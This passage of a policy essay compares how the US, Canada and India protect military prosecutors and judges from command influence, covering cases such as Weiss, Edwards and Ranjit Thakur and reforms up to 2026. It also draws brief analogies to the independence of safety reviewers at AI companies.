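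The Navy court's reading follows the text closely, but it has the odd result that a commander who badly wants a trial can often have one even after an independent prosecutor has found the evidence too weak. The assault charges also gave the general leverage. Before the judge stepped in, Kruse had agreed to plead guilty to lesser charges, including drunk driving, in return for the general dropping the assault charges.

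### The argument over command authority

Defenders of the old system argue mainly that it supports discipline. Goldberg cites Thomas Spoehr, a retired three-star general, who argued in 2019 that authority over courts-martial helps officers enforce good order and ensures that more cases go to trial. Commanders also answer for everything that happens in their units, so it can seem unfair for a lawyer from elsewhere to decide which of a unit's crimes to prosecute. And a commander may know things that never reach a case file, such as which sergeant the younger soldiers are afraid of.

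Reformers reply that responsibility for the unit creates the conflict of interest. An officer who answers for a unit's record and readiness has a reason to keep an assault quiet, particularly if the suspect is good at his job. Local knowledge is valuable, but a commander can pass it to the prosecutor without also making the decision. Commanders also have other tools for keeping order. For example, while the special trial counsel was considering Kruse's case, Kruse's commanding officer ordered him to have no contact with his wife.

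The reformers have the stronger arguments, except perhaps on Spoehr's point about the number of trials. Prosecutors who apply a strict standard may well turn down cases that a commander would have sent to court. That spares some people a trial on weak evidence, but it also keeps some victims' cases from being tried.

*Dividing the caseload* (2026), a post on a military justice reform blog, makes a separate complaint that running two charging systems side by side is wasteful. It raises the possibility that commanders now decide so few cases that the prosecutors should take those too.

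### What the first figures show

In its first full year, the Army's office reviewed more than 9,500 criminal investigations and took authority over 5,600 of them, according to an Army report quoted in the same post. The Air Force's office had 64 courts-martial awaiting trial in February 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Office of Special Trial Counsel releases year in review*.

The Navy has published more detail. In the year to September 2025, its office received 2,666 investigations, 23 percent more than the year before, and closed 2,746 cases. It prosecuted 88 of the Navy's 170 courts-martial, according to the U.S. Navy's *Report on Military Justice for Fiscal Year 2025*. That is roughly one trial for every 31 closed cases. The ratio looks low, but it is not enough to tell whether the prosecutors were too cautious or the evidence was poor. Some closed cases may also have gone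 back to a commander.

Outcomes are even harder to interpret. The Department of the Air Force (2025) reported holding 137 general courts-martial, the most serious kind, in the same year, a quarter fewer than the year before. Of these, 32 ended in acquittal. Special courts-martial that could impose a bad-conduct discharge rose by 15 percent. Spoehr's prediction fits the fall in general courts-martial but not the rise in special ones. The figures also combine the prosecutors' cases with the commanders', so nobody can tell from them which group chooses stronger cases.

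The reform was supposed to increase trust. In the first survey on the subject, 65 percent of men and 44 percent of women trusted the offices, according to *Incidents of sexual assault, harassment continue to drop in US military* (Kime, 2026). The gap matters because the offices exist largely to deal with sexual offences, which women in the armed forces suffer at much higher rates. The results don't show whether trust has risen, because there is no earlier survey to compare them with.

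Kime also reported an estimate of about 20,500 sexual assaults in fiscal 2025, down from 29,000 in fiscal 2023. The prosecutors deserve little credit for this, since the numbers were already falling before they started. The advocacy group Protect Our Defenders warned in *New Pentagon Report Claims Progress* (2026) that fear of reporting might explain the lower figures. This objection is weaker than it would be for a count of official complaints, because the estimate comes from a survey, though people can also be afraid to answer surveys honestly.

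None of these numbers measures whether prosecutors felt free to make unpopular decisions. The rules on who can remove military judges and prosecutors, and the two occasions when civilian leaders dismissed senior lawyers, are better evidence of that.

### Why military judges have no guaranteed term

The Supreme Court considered the independence of military judges in *Weiss v. United States* (1994). Two Marines who had pleaded guilty at courts-martial argued that their trials had denied them due process because a judge without a fixed term could not be independent.

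The justices rejected the argument. The Constitution gives Congress authority over the rules for the armed forces, so the case for fixed terms had to be weighty enough to override the balance Congress had struck, and they held that it was not. American courts-martial had never had judges with fixed terms, and the justices thought other rules could also secure impartiality. Military judges answered to the judge advocate general, the top lawyer of their service, who had no stake in any particular trial. The convening authority could not write their performance reports. Article 37 banned pressure on them, and a civilian appeals court could correct any that occurred. When Goldberg wrote in 2021, *Weiss* was the only case in which the Supreme Court had mentioned unlawful command influence, and it did so in passing.

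Congress has since required minimum assignment periods for trial judges, under regulations that allow exceptions. According to the Air Force, judges on the services' own appeals courts serve at least three years, also with exceptions. The five civilian judges of the highest military court serve 15-year terms (Allen 2025, *Maintaining Military Justice in the Face of Presidential Expansionism*).

After only three years, an American military judge who wants another good post still depends on the service's senior lawyers, whereas Canada lets its military judges stay in office until they retire. American judges do have protection against sudden removal. The court-martial rules set out an initial inquiry, a standard of proof and an ethics commission, and the judge must have notice of the complaint and a chance to respond.

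The weak point in *Weiss* is its heavy reliance on the judge advocate general to protect judges from commanders. That officer could do so, but in 1994 the justices had little reason to ask how the officer's own independence would be protected.

### The dismissal of the Army's first lead prosecutor

In early December 2023, weeks before the new offices took up their powers, the secretary of the army dismissed Brigadier General Warren Wells, the Army's first lead special trial counsel. Her spokesperson cited "a loss of trust and confidence". The secretary had just learned of an email Wells sent about a decade earlier, when he led a regional office of defence lawyers. According to the spokesperson, the email criticised changes in the response to sexual assault and was dismissive of civilian control of the military.

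There was a reasonable case for removing him, because the Army had created the job largely to win the confidence of people who report sexual assault, and the email would have made that harder. The Military Justice Review Panel took no position on whether the decision was right, but it was troubled that the secretary had followed no apparent procedure. The 2022 policy allowed removal only for cause and required each service to write down the grounds and the process. The Army's rule stated only that the secretary alone could remove the lead counsel. The Navy's allowed removal when the secretary "loses confidence", and the Air Force's listed specific grounds. No service had written a procedure to follow before a removal. The panel recommended at least notice and an opportunity to be heard, although it acknowledged that US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors in civilian courts, have neither.

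The dismissal may also have affected cases that Wells never handled. The panel found that it led to substantial litigation over unlawful command influence. Defence lawyers had reason to object, because any prosecutor in the new office could conclude that the secretary would not tolerate someone who seemed unsympathetic to sexual assault complaints, and might hesitate to drop a weak one. This could happen even if the secretary intended no such message.

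Article 37 offered limited help because it only partly covers the service secretaries. Its ban on reprimands applies to them because they can convene courts-martial, but its rule on performance reports generally does not, because they are civilians. The article therefore does not stop a secretary from marking down the lead counsel for a decision to prosecute or not. The panel pointed out that anyone in uniform who did this to influence a case would be breaking the law. In *Boyce* the government conceded that the courts' rulings on command influence applied to the secretary of the air force, but that concession does not close the gap in other cases. The panel proposed extending the relevant bans to the service secretaries, the secretary of defence, the vice president and the president.

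The panel also asked Congress to consider having the lead counsel report to the judge advocate general instead of the service secretary. A secretary is a political appointee and may not be a lawyer. The chief defence lawyers already report to the service's top lawyer, and giving prosecutors a higher reporting line could suggest that their independence matters more than that of the defence. The judge advocates general still supply most of the offices' people and money, so the offices are less separate than they look. In the Air Force, for example, the judge advocate general personally approves each lawyer assigned to the office. The Air Force expected its office to cost about $8 million a year once fully staffed, but budget cuts prevented the increase planned for 2025.

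### The firings of February 2025

The panel sent its report to Congress on 17 January 2025. The next month Pete Hegseth, the new secretary of defence, fired the judge advocates general whom the panel had proposed as supervisors. Allen reports two dismissals, in the Army and the Air Force, while Defense One's *Pentagon would have to explain future JAG firings under NDAA provision* (2025) reports three, including one in the Navy.

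Hegseth gave no clear public reason for the firings beyond his view of military lawyers as "roadblocks" to action. Allen argues that this view, together with Hegseth's earlier lobbying for clemency for three service members accused of war crimes, suggests hostility to war crimes prosecutions in general. The firings removed the officers who supervise the military judges, and whose detachment from particular cases had reassured the Supreme Court in *Weiss*. A defence secretary is still entitled to senior lawyers whose advice he trusts, and much of a judge advocate general's work is advising on operations and policy rather than on trials. In the Air Force, a deputy was still performing the duties of judge advocate general at the end of September.

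Allen suggests that the special trial counsel may make it somewhat harder for an administration to block war crimes prosecutions, because murder is a covered offence. That is true as long as the lead counsel can refuse a request without losing the job. The lead counsel reports to a secretary whom the president appoints, and the secretary's superior can also remove the lead counsel for cause.

Congress responded by requiring the Pentagon to notify it and give a reason when removing a judge advocate general. The requirement is in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY26 NDAA Summary* (2025) also lists the joint chiefs and the combatant commanders as covered, but not the lead special trial counsel. Defense One reported that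 the notice would come soon after the dismissal, so it cannot prevent one. Members of Congress have since proposed closer oversight of how the Pentagon removes and promotes officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

Because Congress moved these decisions, a commander who wants to bury a sexual assault case, or to force one to trial as a covered offence, now has to get past a prosecutor whose career that commander does not control. But whoever can dismiss the head of the prosecutors' separate reporting line can still put pressure on them. Few people have that power, and they are easier to watch than hundreds of commanders, but a single dismissal can unsettle every prosecutor in a service. An AI company would face the same problem if it took safety reviewers out of the product teams and had them report to the chief executive. Product managers would lose their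 power over the reviewers, but the chief executive, who usually wants the launch as well, would still have power over them.

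## Canada: protected military judges who remain officers

Canada has tried to make its military judges independent without taking them out of the armed forces. The judges hold a rank and belong to the chain of command, but their superiors cannot dismiss them, set their pay or choose their cases. In *R. v. Edwards* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld this arrangement six to one, although several military judges had ruled that it left them too exposed to their superiors.

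### Corporal Généreux's court-martial

A five-member General Court Martial convicted Corporal Michel Généreux of three drug offences and absence without leave. The court existed only for his case. The convening authority chose the members, who decided whether he was guilty. The Judge Advocate General, the senior lawyer of the armed forces, chose a military lawyer to preside over legal matters. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial, with one of its nine judges dissenting.

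The Court applied three conditions of judicial independence from *Valente v. The Queen*, a 1985 case about civilian judges. One of them, security of tenure, requires that a judge hold office until retirement, for a fixed term or for a specific task, and that the executive cannot end the appointment at its discretion. Généreux's court failed this test because the Judge Advocate General picked the presiding lawyer case by case and could stop choosing one whose rulings he disliked.

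Financial security means that the law fixes a judge's right to a salary and pension, so the executive cannot use them to pressure the judge. Officers' pay depended partly on performance evaluations, and at the time of the trial no rule stopped superiors from considering an officer's work at a court-martial in those evaluations. Later decisions also required an independent commission to take part in setting judges' pay.

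Administrative independence means that judges control the decisions that bear "directly and immediately" on judging, such as who hears a case and when the court sits. In Généreux's case, an officer in the chain of command made those decisions.

The Court did not object to officers acting as judges. Chief Justice Antonio Lamer conceded that their place in the hierarchy kept a military court from being absolutely independent. But he wrote that the constitution did not require absolute independence, and that officers would be "sensitive to the need for discipline, obedience and duty". Parliament could therefore keep officers as military judges if it protected them properly.

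### The protections that followed

By the time the Court ruled, new regulations already gave military judges terms of two to four years. Lamer thought fixed terms would be enough if someone other than the Judge Advocate General made the appointments. But in 2011 the Court Martial Appeal Court held in *R. v. Leblanc* that renewable fixed terms were unconstitutional as well. A judge near the end of a term depends on whoever decides whether to grant another. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are in a similar position every year.

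David and Fowler, in *R v Edwards and Independence of Canadian Military Judiciary*, call *Généreux* a key factor behind Bill C-25, a 1998 statute that rebuilt much of the system. Together with later amendments, it gave Canada these protections:

- The federal cabinet appoints military judges, who stay in office until the age of 60 unless they leave or the cabinet removes them for cause. Removal requires a recommendation from the Military Judges Inquiry Committee, which consists of three appeal court judges. A commander therefore cannot threaten a judge with the loss of the job.

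- Judges have their own pay scale, and a separate compensation committee reviews it every four years. Superiors may not write any report on a judge that could affect pay, posting or promotion. This goes further than Article 37's rule for American panel members, which limits such reports without banning them.

- The Chief Military Judge assigns judges to cases. He or she may also give them other duties, but only ones compatible with judging. Commanders cannot steer a sensitive case to a sympathetic judge or bury an awkward judge in other work.

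- A court administrator convenes each trial and appoints the panel, so the commander who wants a conviction no longer chooses the people who vote on it.

- A Director of Military Prosecutions decides which charges go to a court-martial. A commander can no longer force a weak case to trial.

The director is not completely independent, because the Judge Advocate General has general supervision of the director's work and may give instructions about prosecutions in general or about a particular case. These instructions must be in writing, and the director must make them public. The director may keep an instruction about a particular case confidential if publishing it would not be in the best interests of military justice, but the defence minister still receives a copy.

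The Judge Advocate General's *General Instructions in Respect of Prosecutions* (2000) required the Director of Military Prosecutions to write and publish prosecution policies. One of these, *Accountability, Independence and Consultation* (2000), describes an individual prosecutor's freedom as "a delegated independence". Prosecutors follow the director's instructions, and the Judge Advocate General can direct their work only through the director. No other officer outside the prosecution service may direct it.

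The rule on written instructions leaves the supervisor's power in place but makes it harder to use quietly. A Judge Advocate General with a good reason to intervene can still do so, but one who wants to protect a friend has to sign a document that the minister will receive and the defence may read. The rule cannot prevent an informal hint, though it gives the director an easy way to respond, by asking for the hint in writing.

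It also does little about the director's own career. Before the latest reform, the defence minister appointed the director for a renewable four-year term, according to the Department of National Defence's *The Office of the Judge Advocate General*. The appeal court had rejected that kind of term for judges.

### The charges against the chief military judge

In October 2015, the Judge Advocate General's office sent the inquiry committee an ethics complaint alleging that Colonel Dutil, the Chief Military Judge, had a personal relationship with a court reporter under his command. An appeal court judge examined the complaint and recommended in February 2016 that the committee take no further action.

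The military police either continued investigating or started again. In January 2018 Dutil was facing eight charges under the Code of Service Discipline, the disciplinary law that covers everyone in the forces. David and Fowler infer that someone in the executive was unhappy with the committee's answer. A more innocent explanation is that the committee decides only whether a judge should stay in office and cannot convict or punish anyone. Either way, the armed forces had a second way to act against a judge after the protected process had left him alone.

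The prosecution was then left without a judge. Dutil handed his functions to a deputy, Lieutenant-Colonel d'Auteuil, who decided in June 2019 that he could not try his own chief. D'Auteuil also refused to assign a colleague, for much the same reasons. The Director of Military Prosecutions asked the Federal Court to compel him to assign one and lost on 3 March 2020. Eight days later the director withdrew the remaining charges, and that month Dutil reached the compulsory retirement age. He had not heard a case for about two years, and no court had decided whether he had done anything wrong.

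While that litigation was under way, the Chief of the Defence Staff, who heads the armed forces, issued an order, dated 2 October 2019, that gave the Deputy Vice Chief of the Defence Staff a commanding officer's disciplinary powers over military judges. A general with no judicial role now had formal authority to start proceedings against any of them. One argument for this was that someone had to handle misconduct by judges, and a single senior officer was easier to watch than several.

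Defence lawyers challenged the order in a series of trials. In early 2020, a military judge held in *R. v. Pett* that the order breached the accused's right to an independent tribunal, and declared it of no force. The Chief of the Defence Staff left it in place. Judges then began to halt trials. They continued after he suspended the order because they thought the remaining rules had the same defect. Military judges took this view in 15 reported cases involving 17 service members. The charges in the halted cases included cocaine trafficking and sexual assault.

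These rulings suggest that the protections worked, because a few officers serving as judges told the head of the armed forces that his order was unlawful and kept their posts. But the judges were also ruling on whether they themselves could face military discipline, so they had a personal stake in the answer. Complainants in the sexual assault cases bore much of the resulting harm.

The Court Martial Appeal Court set the halts aside and ordered the trials to proceed. It held that the inquiry committee could not replace the disciplinary system, because the committee has no power to punish.

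### The majority in *Edwards*

Nine accused service members took the issue to the Supreme Court. They argued that only civilians could be independent military judges, and pointed out that the United Kingdom and New Zealand already used them. Justice Nicholas Kasirer, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Court had to decide only whether Canada's system met the constitutional minimum, and that Parliament could choose among the systems that did.

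Kasirer accepted that a soldier is entitled to the same standard of independence as a civilian defendant. He wrote that Parliament could meet that standard differently because military judges must be ready to hold trials in a theatre of operations. A judge at a base under attack has to follow the same emergency orders as everyone else.

The test was whether a reasonable and informed person, viewing the matter realistically and practically, would see the judges as independent. Kasirer found that the law now met all three *Valente* conditions. The accused did not dispute the condition of financial security.

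Discipline was a harder issue because a court-martial can sentence an officer to dismissal from the forces, and only an officer could be a military judge. A conviction might therefore remove a judge without involving the inquiry committee. Kasirer rejected that reading. He held that only the cabinet can remove a judge from office, and only after the committee recommends it, whatever sentence a court-martial passes. This may be the most useful part of the judgment for military judges, since it closes a gap that the statute had arguably left open.

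Kasirer also relied on the steps required before a trial. Anyone who wants to charge a judge must first take legal advice, and the Director of Military Prosecutions must agree to proceed. A retaliatory prosecution or an order intended to interfere with a judge's work would be unlawful. Judges also swear an oath of impartiality, and he thought an informed person would expect them to keep it or step aside.

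### The dissent and the critics

Justice Andromache Karakatsanis agreed that an officer can be a judge. She objected only to letting military authorities discipline such judges, and would have struck down the law to that extent. In her view, a body run by judges could handle their discipline.

One of her reasons was the breadth of military offences. A civilian judge can be prosecuted for crimes like anyone else, but a military judge can also be charged with insubordinate behaviour, drunkenness or conduct "to the prejudice of good order and discipline". A superior who dislikes a ruling could use a charge that vague against the judge without mentioning the ruling. In 2019, Parliament had also repealed the judges' exemption from summary hearings, in which a commander without legal training can decide minor cases and impose penalties up to a reduction in rank.

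She had little faith in the screening by prosecutors, because their director answers to the Judge Advocate General, who outranked every military judge. She had little faith in the oath either. All judges swear one, so if an oath were enough, no claim that a court lacked institutional independence could ever succeed.

Recusal was also a weak safeguard. Canada had only three military judges at the time, all in the same unit, and the law did not provide for temporary replacements. If one judge had reason to doubt his own impartiality, the others probably had reason to doubt theirs. That could leave no one to hear the case, as had already happened with Dutil.

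The two opinions also disagreed about what that case meant. Karakatsanis thought a charge alone could in effect remove a judge from the bench. Kasirer answered that Dutil had kept his office, and that a fellow judge had decided not to assign him cases. Kasirer was right about Dutil's legal position, but a commander who only wanted a particular judge to stop hearing cases would still have got that result.

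David and Fowler agree with Karakatsanis. They argue that the majority guarded against clumsy retaliation, which is easy to recognise and challenge, but neglected subtler uses of discretion over discipline, grievances and administration. They also wonder what orders a commander would need to give someone whose duties are almost entirely judicial. Kasirer's example of a deployed court is only a partial answer, because the disciplinary code also applies to judges at home.

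They also fault the Court for not discussing *Grieves v. United Kingdom* (2003), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a naval court-martial because its judge was a serving officer. This criticism is weaker because the naval judge returned to ordinary naval work between trials, so he depended on the navy for his next job. Canada's military judges do not normally need a next job.

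On balance, the dissent has the better argument about discipline, mainly because the danger it described had recently occurred. The majority's safeguards would probably defeat an openly retaliatory prosecution, but they do much less to protect a judge who spends two years under investigation and is never convicted.

### Two reviews and the 2026 Act

Two former Supreme Court judges had meanwhile examined the system as a matter of policy. One of them, Morris Fish, recommended in 2021 that military judges no longer be members of the armed forces and that the government instead appoint civilians with experience of military life. At meetings with service members, many of them junior, Fish heard that judges went easier on senior officers. Some members worried that a judge might "toe the party line" in a sensitive case.

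These were impressions, and Fish offered no opinion on whether the existing system was constitutional. Partly for that reason, the Supreme Court of Canada gave his report little weight in *Edwards*. Still, his proposal would have removed the problem that divided the Court, since a civilian judge has no commanding officer. David and Fowler add that senior ranks seemed to support it, which weakens the claim that discipline depends on having judges in uniform.

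In her 2022 review of sexual misconduct, Louise Arbour found that the military justice system's handling of it had "eroded trust and morale". She recommended giving civilian authorities exclusive jurisdiction over some sexual offences.

The government introduced Bill C-66 in March 2024, about five weeks before the ruling in *Edwards*, but Parliament never passed it. A successor, Bill C-11, followed in September 2025 and received royal assent on 18 June 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the National Defence Act and other Acts*.

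The new Act takes away the armed forces' power to investigate and prosecute Criminal Code sexual offences committed in Canada, but not those committed abroad. The government said in a statement that one aim was "greater independence from the chain of command in sensitive cases" (quoted in *Bill C-11 receives Royal Assent*, 2026). Before passing the bill, the Senate added a requirement for an independent review of key parts of the law after three years. The minister would then have a year to publish case data and give an opinion on repeal (Narcity, *Civilian justice system takes over from military police on sexual offence complaints*).

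The Act carries out Arbour's recommendation on jurisdiction but only some of Fish's recommendations. In *CDS/DM Message* (Fox and Carignan, 2026), the defence department's top official and the Chief of the Defence Staff say it implements "key recommendations" from Fish's review. The Act does not carry out his first recommendation, and military judges still belong to the armed forces.

Four of the nine accused in *Edwards* faced charges of sexual assault. Similar cases arising in Canada will now go to civilian courts, whose judges have no military superiors. This goes further than the United States, where special military prosecutors still bring such cases before courts-martial. The disagreement between Kasirer and Karakatsanis still matters for all other offences, because military judges can still hear them.

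### Whether a reviewer can stay inside the hierarchy

Canada's experience suggests that a reviewer can work inside a hierarchy and still be independent of it, but only if the reviewer's protections also cover discipline. The rules on military judges' tenure, pay and assignments worked fairly well. The problems arose because the judges were still subject to the same general code of conduct as everyone else in the military.

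AI companies have codes like that too. Safety reviewers, like other employees, have to follow rules on confidentiality, security and behaviour at work, and a company could hardly exempt them. But a promise never to dismiss a reviewer over a safety finding gives much less protection if the executive who wants the launch can open an investigation into how the reviewer handled a document. Kasirer could at least say that retaliation against a judge was unlawful and that courts would correct it. An employee may have weaker remedies, and may never find out why the investigation started.

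It would be safer for outside directors, or another body that does not answer to the chief executive, to handle complaints against reviewers. That body should also decide whether a reviewer keeps working during an investigation. Otherwise an accusation made a month before a launch could remove a reviewer as effectively as a dismissal. A small review team also needs substitutes from outside the company, because close colleagues may be unable to judge one another, as Canada's military judges found.

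The rule on written instructions would be easy to copy. A chief executive could still instruct the reviewer to shorten or drop a test, but only in writing, with a copy to the board. The company would publish the instruction unless the reviewer, rather than the executive, saw a good reason to withhold it, such as a security risk.

Protections for tenure and pay are harder to transfer to a company. A judge appointed at 45 can ignore the chain of command's opinion for 15 years, but few companies would promise a safety reviewer a job for that long, and the reviewer's technical knowledge might become outdated. A separate pay committee would also achieve little if much of the pay came in company shares, which may rise when a product ships. A single long term that the company cannot renew would avoid the problem in *Leblanc*. The reviewer would still need another job afterwards, and if reviewers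 usually move to a product team at the same company, that team's managers will have some influence over them from the start.

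## India: an outside tribunal administered by the defence ministry

While Canada protected its military judges inside the armed forces, India kept most of its old court-martial system, and Parliament created the Armed Forces Tribunal in 2007 as an outside body to correct it. The tribunal can overturn a court-martial's verdict, but it depends for money, staff and appointments on the defence ministry, which is also the opposing party in its cases.

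### What a commander can do under the Army Act

The Army Act 1950 followed the British model and gave commanders much the same powers that the major-general had in Findlay's case. A senior officer convenes a general court-martial and picks its members. The court needs at least five officers, each with three years' commissioned service, and at least four must be captains or above. If the accused is an officer, no member may be junior to him unless the convening officer thinks nobody of suitable rank is available. In *Union of India v. Charanjit S. Gill* (2000), the Supreme Court of India applied a similar rule to the judge-advocate, the legal adviser who sits with the court. These rules stop an officer's juniors from judging him, but they don't make anyone on the court independent of the officer who convened it.

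A general court-martial's verdict has no legal effect until a senior officer confirms it. *Section 160 in The Army Act, 1950*, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, allows that officer to send a finding or sentence back for revision once. The officers who tried the case must reconsider it, unless one of them is unavoidably absent, and the confirming officer may direct them to hear more evidence.

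This power is useful because it lets the army easily correct a legal mistake before anyone goes to prison. But the section covers any finding that needs confirmation, so the confirming officer can return an acquittal too. The members then have to give him a second finding, knowing that he disliked the first even if he doesn't say what he wants.

Until 2007, the Act gave a convicted soldier no appeal to a court. According to the text on CourtBook, a legal research site, he could petition the confirming officer before confirmation and, afterwards, the government, the army chief or another officer senior to the one who had confirmed the result. In *S.N. Mukherjee v. Union of India* (1990), the Supreme Court held that those who decided such petitions did not have to give reasons, so a soldier could lose at every stage without learning why.

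Minor cases can go to a summary court-martial, where the commanding officer of the accused's own unit acts as the court. Two other people attend, but the commanding officer alone decides.

### Bedi and Ranjit Thakur

In *Lt. Col. Prithi Pal Singh Bedi v. Union of India* (1982), three officers facing general courts-martial challenged how the army had chosen the members. The army's rules required officers from different "corps", as far as practicable, and the petitioners wanted that word read broadly so that the members would come from further away.

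The Supreme Court rejected their argument. It accepted that the rule's purpose was to keep members free of command influence, but held that a single battalion could count as a corps, so members from outside the accused's battalion would be independent enough. All five officers assigned to try Bedi came from a single infantry division, though from different brigades and regiments.

This part of the judgment is unconvincing. An officer from the next battalion may not know the accused, which helps protect him from personal grudges. But both battalions answer to the same divisional commander, so the Court left pressure from above largely unaddressed.

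The judges dismissed all three petitions, but they seem to have been uneasy too, because they ended the judgment by criticising the system they had upheld. They called the absence of even one appeal a "glaring lacuna" when a civilian convict could appeal from court to court. They described confirmation as "poor solace" and compared it to an appeal from Caesar to Caesar's wife. They pointed out that Britain had created a courts-martial appeal court in 1951 and that the United States had done the same at about that time. They urged Parliament to allow at least one appeal, on both facts and law, to a body of people from outside the military. They also objected that courts-martial gave no reasons, even for a death sentence.

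Parliament took 25 years to act on the suggestion. Until then, a soldier who wanted to challenge a court-martial had to persuade an ordinary court to use its constitutional powers of review. Ranjit Thakur's case shows how long that could take.

Thakur, an army signalman, had complained directly to higher officers that his commanding officer was mistreating him. The commanding officer sentenced him to 28 days' rigorous imprisonment for breaking the rules on complaints. On 29 March 1985, while serving that sentence in handcuffs, Thakur refused an order to eat. The next day, the officer he had complained about sat on the summary court-martial that sentenced him to a year's rigorous imprisonment and dismissed him from the army. A general rejected his petition in May. The High Court in Patna later dismissed his case without a full hearing.

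In *Ranjit Thakur v. Union of India* (1987), the Supreme Court quashed the proceedings and ordered the army to reinstate Thakur with back pay, though he had already served his whole sentence. The Court held that a judge should consider whether the person in front of him could reasonably fear bias, rather than ask himself "Am I biased?" This test resembles the American idea of apparent influence, and it meant Thakur did not have to prove what his commander was thinking, which would have been nearly impossible.

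The Court also found the punishment so disproportionate to the offence that this alone justified intervention. A third ground was that nobody had asked Thakur whether he objected to any member of the court-martial, though the Court made that finding subject to a later order. Even a clear right to object would have been an odd remedy here, since the obvious person to object to was the commanding officer running the trial.

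### What the tribunal can do

The Armed Forces Tribunal Act 2007 finally provided the appeal that the judges in *Bedi* had wanted. The tribunal began work in 2009, with its principal bench in New Delhi and others around the country. A bench normally has a judicial member, who is a serving or former High Court judge, and an administrative member, usually a retired officer of major-general's rank or above.

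The judges in *Bedi* had asked for a body of non-military people, so including retired officers was a compromise. There is a decent case for it, because a retired general can tell whether an order was routine or spiteful and no longer needs a promotion. He may still sympathise with commanders, having been one, but he legally has only one of the two votes.

The tribunal hears appeals from courts-martial and decides disputes about service, such as pensions, pay, promotion and discharge. It must allow an appeal if the finding is legally unsustainable, if the court got the law wrong, or if a serious irregularity caused a miscarriage of justice. It can order a retrial or change the sentence, and may increase the sentence after hearing the appellant. The Act excludes the lighter sentences of summary courts-martial from the tribunal's review, along with transfers and postings, so a commander can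 still quietly punish someone with a bad posting.

The Act allowed a further appeal only to the Supreme Court, and in most cases only on a point of law of general public importance, which few pension disputes raise. In 2015 the Supreme Court also discouraged High Courts from reviewing the tribunal's decisions, which left most litigants with no further recourse.

The Court reversed its position in March 2023, in *Union of India v. Parashotam Dass*, and held that High Courts could review the tribunal under their constitutional powers. The ruling followed from *L. Chandra Kumar v. Union of India*, a 1997 decision by seven judges. That decision made judicial review part of the constitution's basic structure, as Raina explains in *Does the Tribunals Reforms Act 2026 meet the standard*, so Parliament cannot remove it. The 2023 ruling matters for independence because High Court judges do not depend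 on the defence ministry for their posts, and a High Court can punish officials who disobey its own orders.

### Ignored orders, empty seats and a transfer

The tribunal's own power to punish disobedience is weak. Under section 19 of its Act, it can imprison people who insult or threaten it or disrupt a hearing. The section does not mention officials who fail to carry out an order, so a ministry that fails to pay a disabled soldier's pension as ordered does not face the same penalty.

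A 2012 government bill would have given the tribunal a High Court's power to punish contempt, but it never became law. The tribunal can still demand explanations and summon officials, and most of its orders don't need to be enforced with a threat of prison. But the ministry loses very little by delaying, and an elderly pensioner may not live to see the end of another round of litigation.

A single vacancy can also stop a bench of the Armed Forces Tribunal from sitting, because each bench pairs a judge with an officer. *Review of Functioning of Tribunal System in the Country* (Sriram, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee found shortages in almost all of the five tribunals it examined in 2026. The income tax tribunal had 27 of its 126 member posts vacant in May. The environmental tribunal had five of the ten judicial members and six of the ten expert members it needed. The committee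 did not examine the Armed Forces Tribunal, but that tribunal has also faced vacancies and relied on the same central government to make appointments.

Tribunal posts can stay vacant without any hostile motive. Governments are often slow to fill posts, and the income tax tribunal's shortage of members presumably hurts the government's own tax collection. But deliberate delay looks the same as ordinary delay, and a ministry that is losing cases before a tribunal has less reason than anyone to fill its vacancies quickly.

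In September 2023, the tribunal transferred a judicial member of its Chandigarh bench to Kolkata. The local bar association alleged that the defence ministry had caused the transfer because the judge had been pressing ministry officials to obey the tribunal's orders. According to the official account, the tribunal's chairperson ordered the transfer for administrative reasons, to meet a need in Kolkata.

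Both accounts are plausible. A chairperson short of members has to move people around, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the ministry asked for the transfer. But because the ministry funds the tribunal and has a stake in its cases, even an innocent transfer looks suspicious. Whether or not the bar association was right, other judges could conclude that a member who insists on compliance risks being transferred.

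The Supreme Court had already proposed a remedy for this sort of dependence in 2010. In the first of several cases brought by the Madras Bar Association, it held that tribunals should get their administrative support from the law ministry, not from the ministry whose disputes they decide. In 2012 the Punjab and Haryana High Court told the government to apply that principle to the Armed Forces Tribunal, but the defence ministry continued to administer it.

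### Fifteen years of rulings on tribunals

The wider argument was over who could appoint tribunal members and set their terms of employment. In 2017 Parliament let the government make those rules. Raina observes that the government is often a party before these tribunals, so it was setting the terms of employment for people who would judge its cases.

In *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank* (2019), the Supreme Court struck down the rules the government had made under that power because they gave the executive too much influence over selection and limited members' terms to three years. The government wrote new rules. In another Madras Bar Association case in 2020, the Court ordered changes to those too and directed the government to create a National Tribunals Commission to take over appointments and administration.

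Instead, the government issued an ordinance in April 2021 that set a minimum age of 50 and four-year terms for tribunal members. The Court struck down both provisions that July. Parliament then passed the Tribunals Reforms Act 2021, which restored both.

Practising lawyers in their forties would have been too young to apply, and older ones would have had to give up their practices for an appointment of only four years. The most likely candidates were therefore retired judges and officials, who might be hoping for another government post afterwards.

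The Court struck down the main provisions of the 2021 Act on 19 November 2025 and gave the government four months to establish the commission, according to Sanskriti IAS's *Tribunal Reforms Act Declared Illegal*. In the statement of reasons for its next bill, the government concedes that the Court had found the provisions contrary to judicial independence and to the Court's earlier rulings.

By this point the government had lost repeatedly on essentially the same issue. The Court's persistence is impressive, but each defeat still left the executive working under its own rules for another year or two, because a court that can only strike down a bad rule has to wait for the executive to write a better one.

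### What the government and Parliament did in 2026

The four-month deadline passed in March without a commission. Hrangbung's *Tribunals at a Crossroads* reports that the Supreme Court that month allowed the government to extend members' expiring terms until 8 September, or until they reached the maximum age. Roy's *New tribunal reforms Bill may be introduced in monsoon session of parliament* reports that the Court had warned that tribunals could not be allowed to become defunct, and that in July the government told it a new bill was almost ready.

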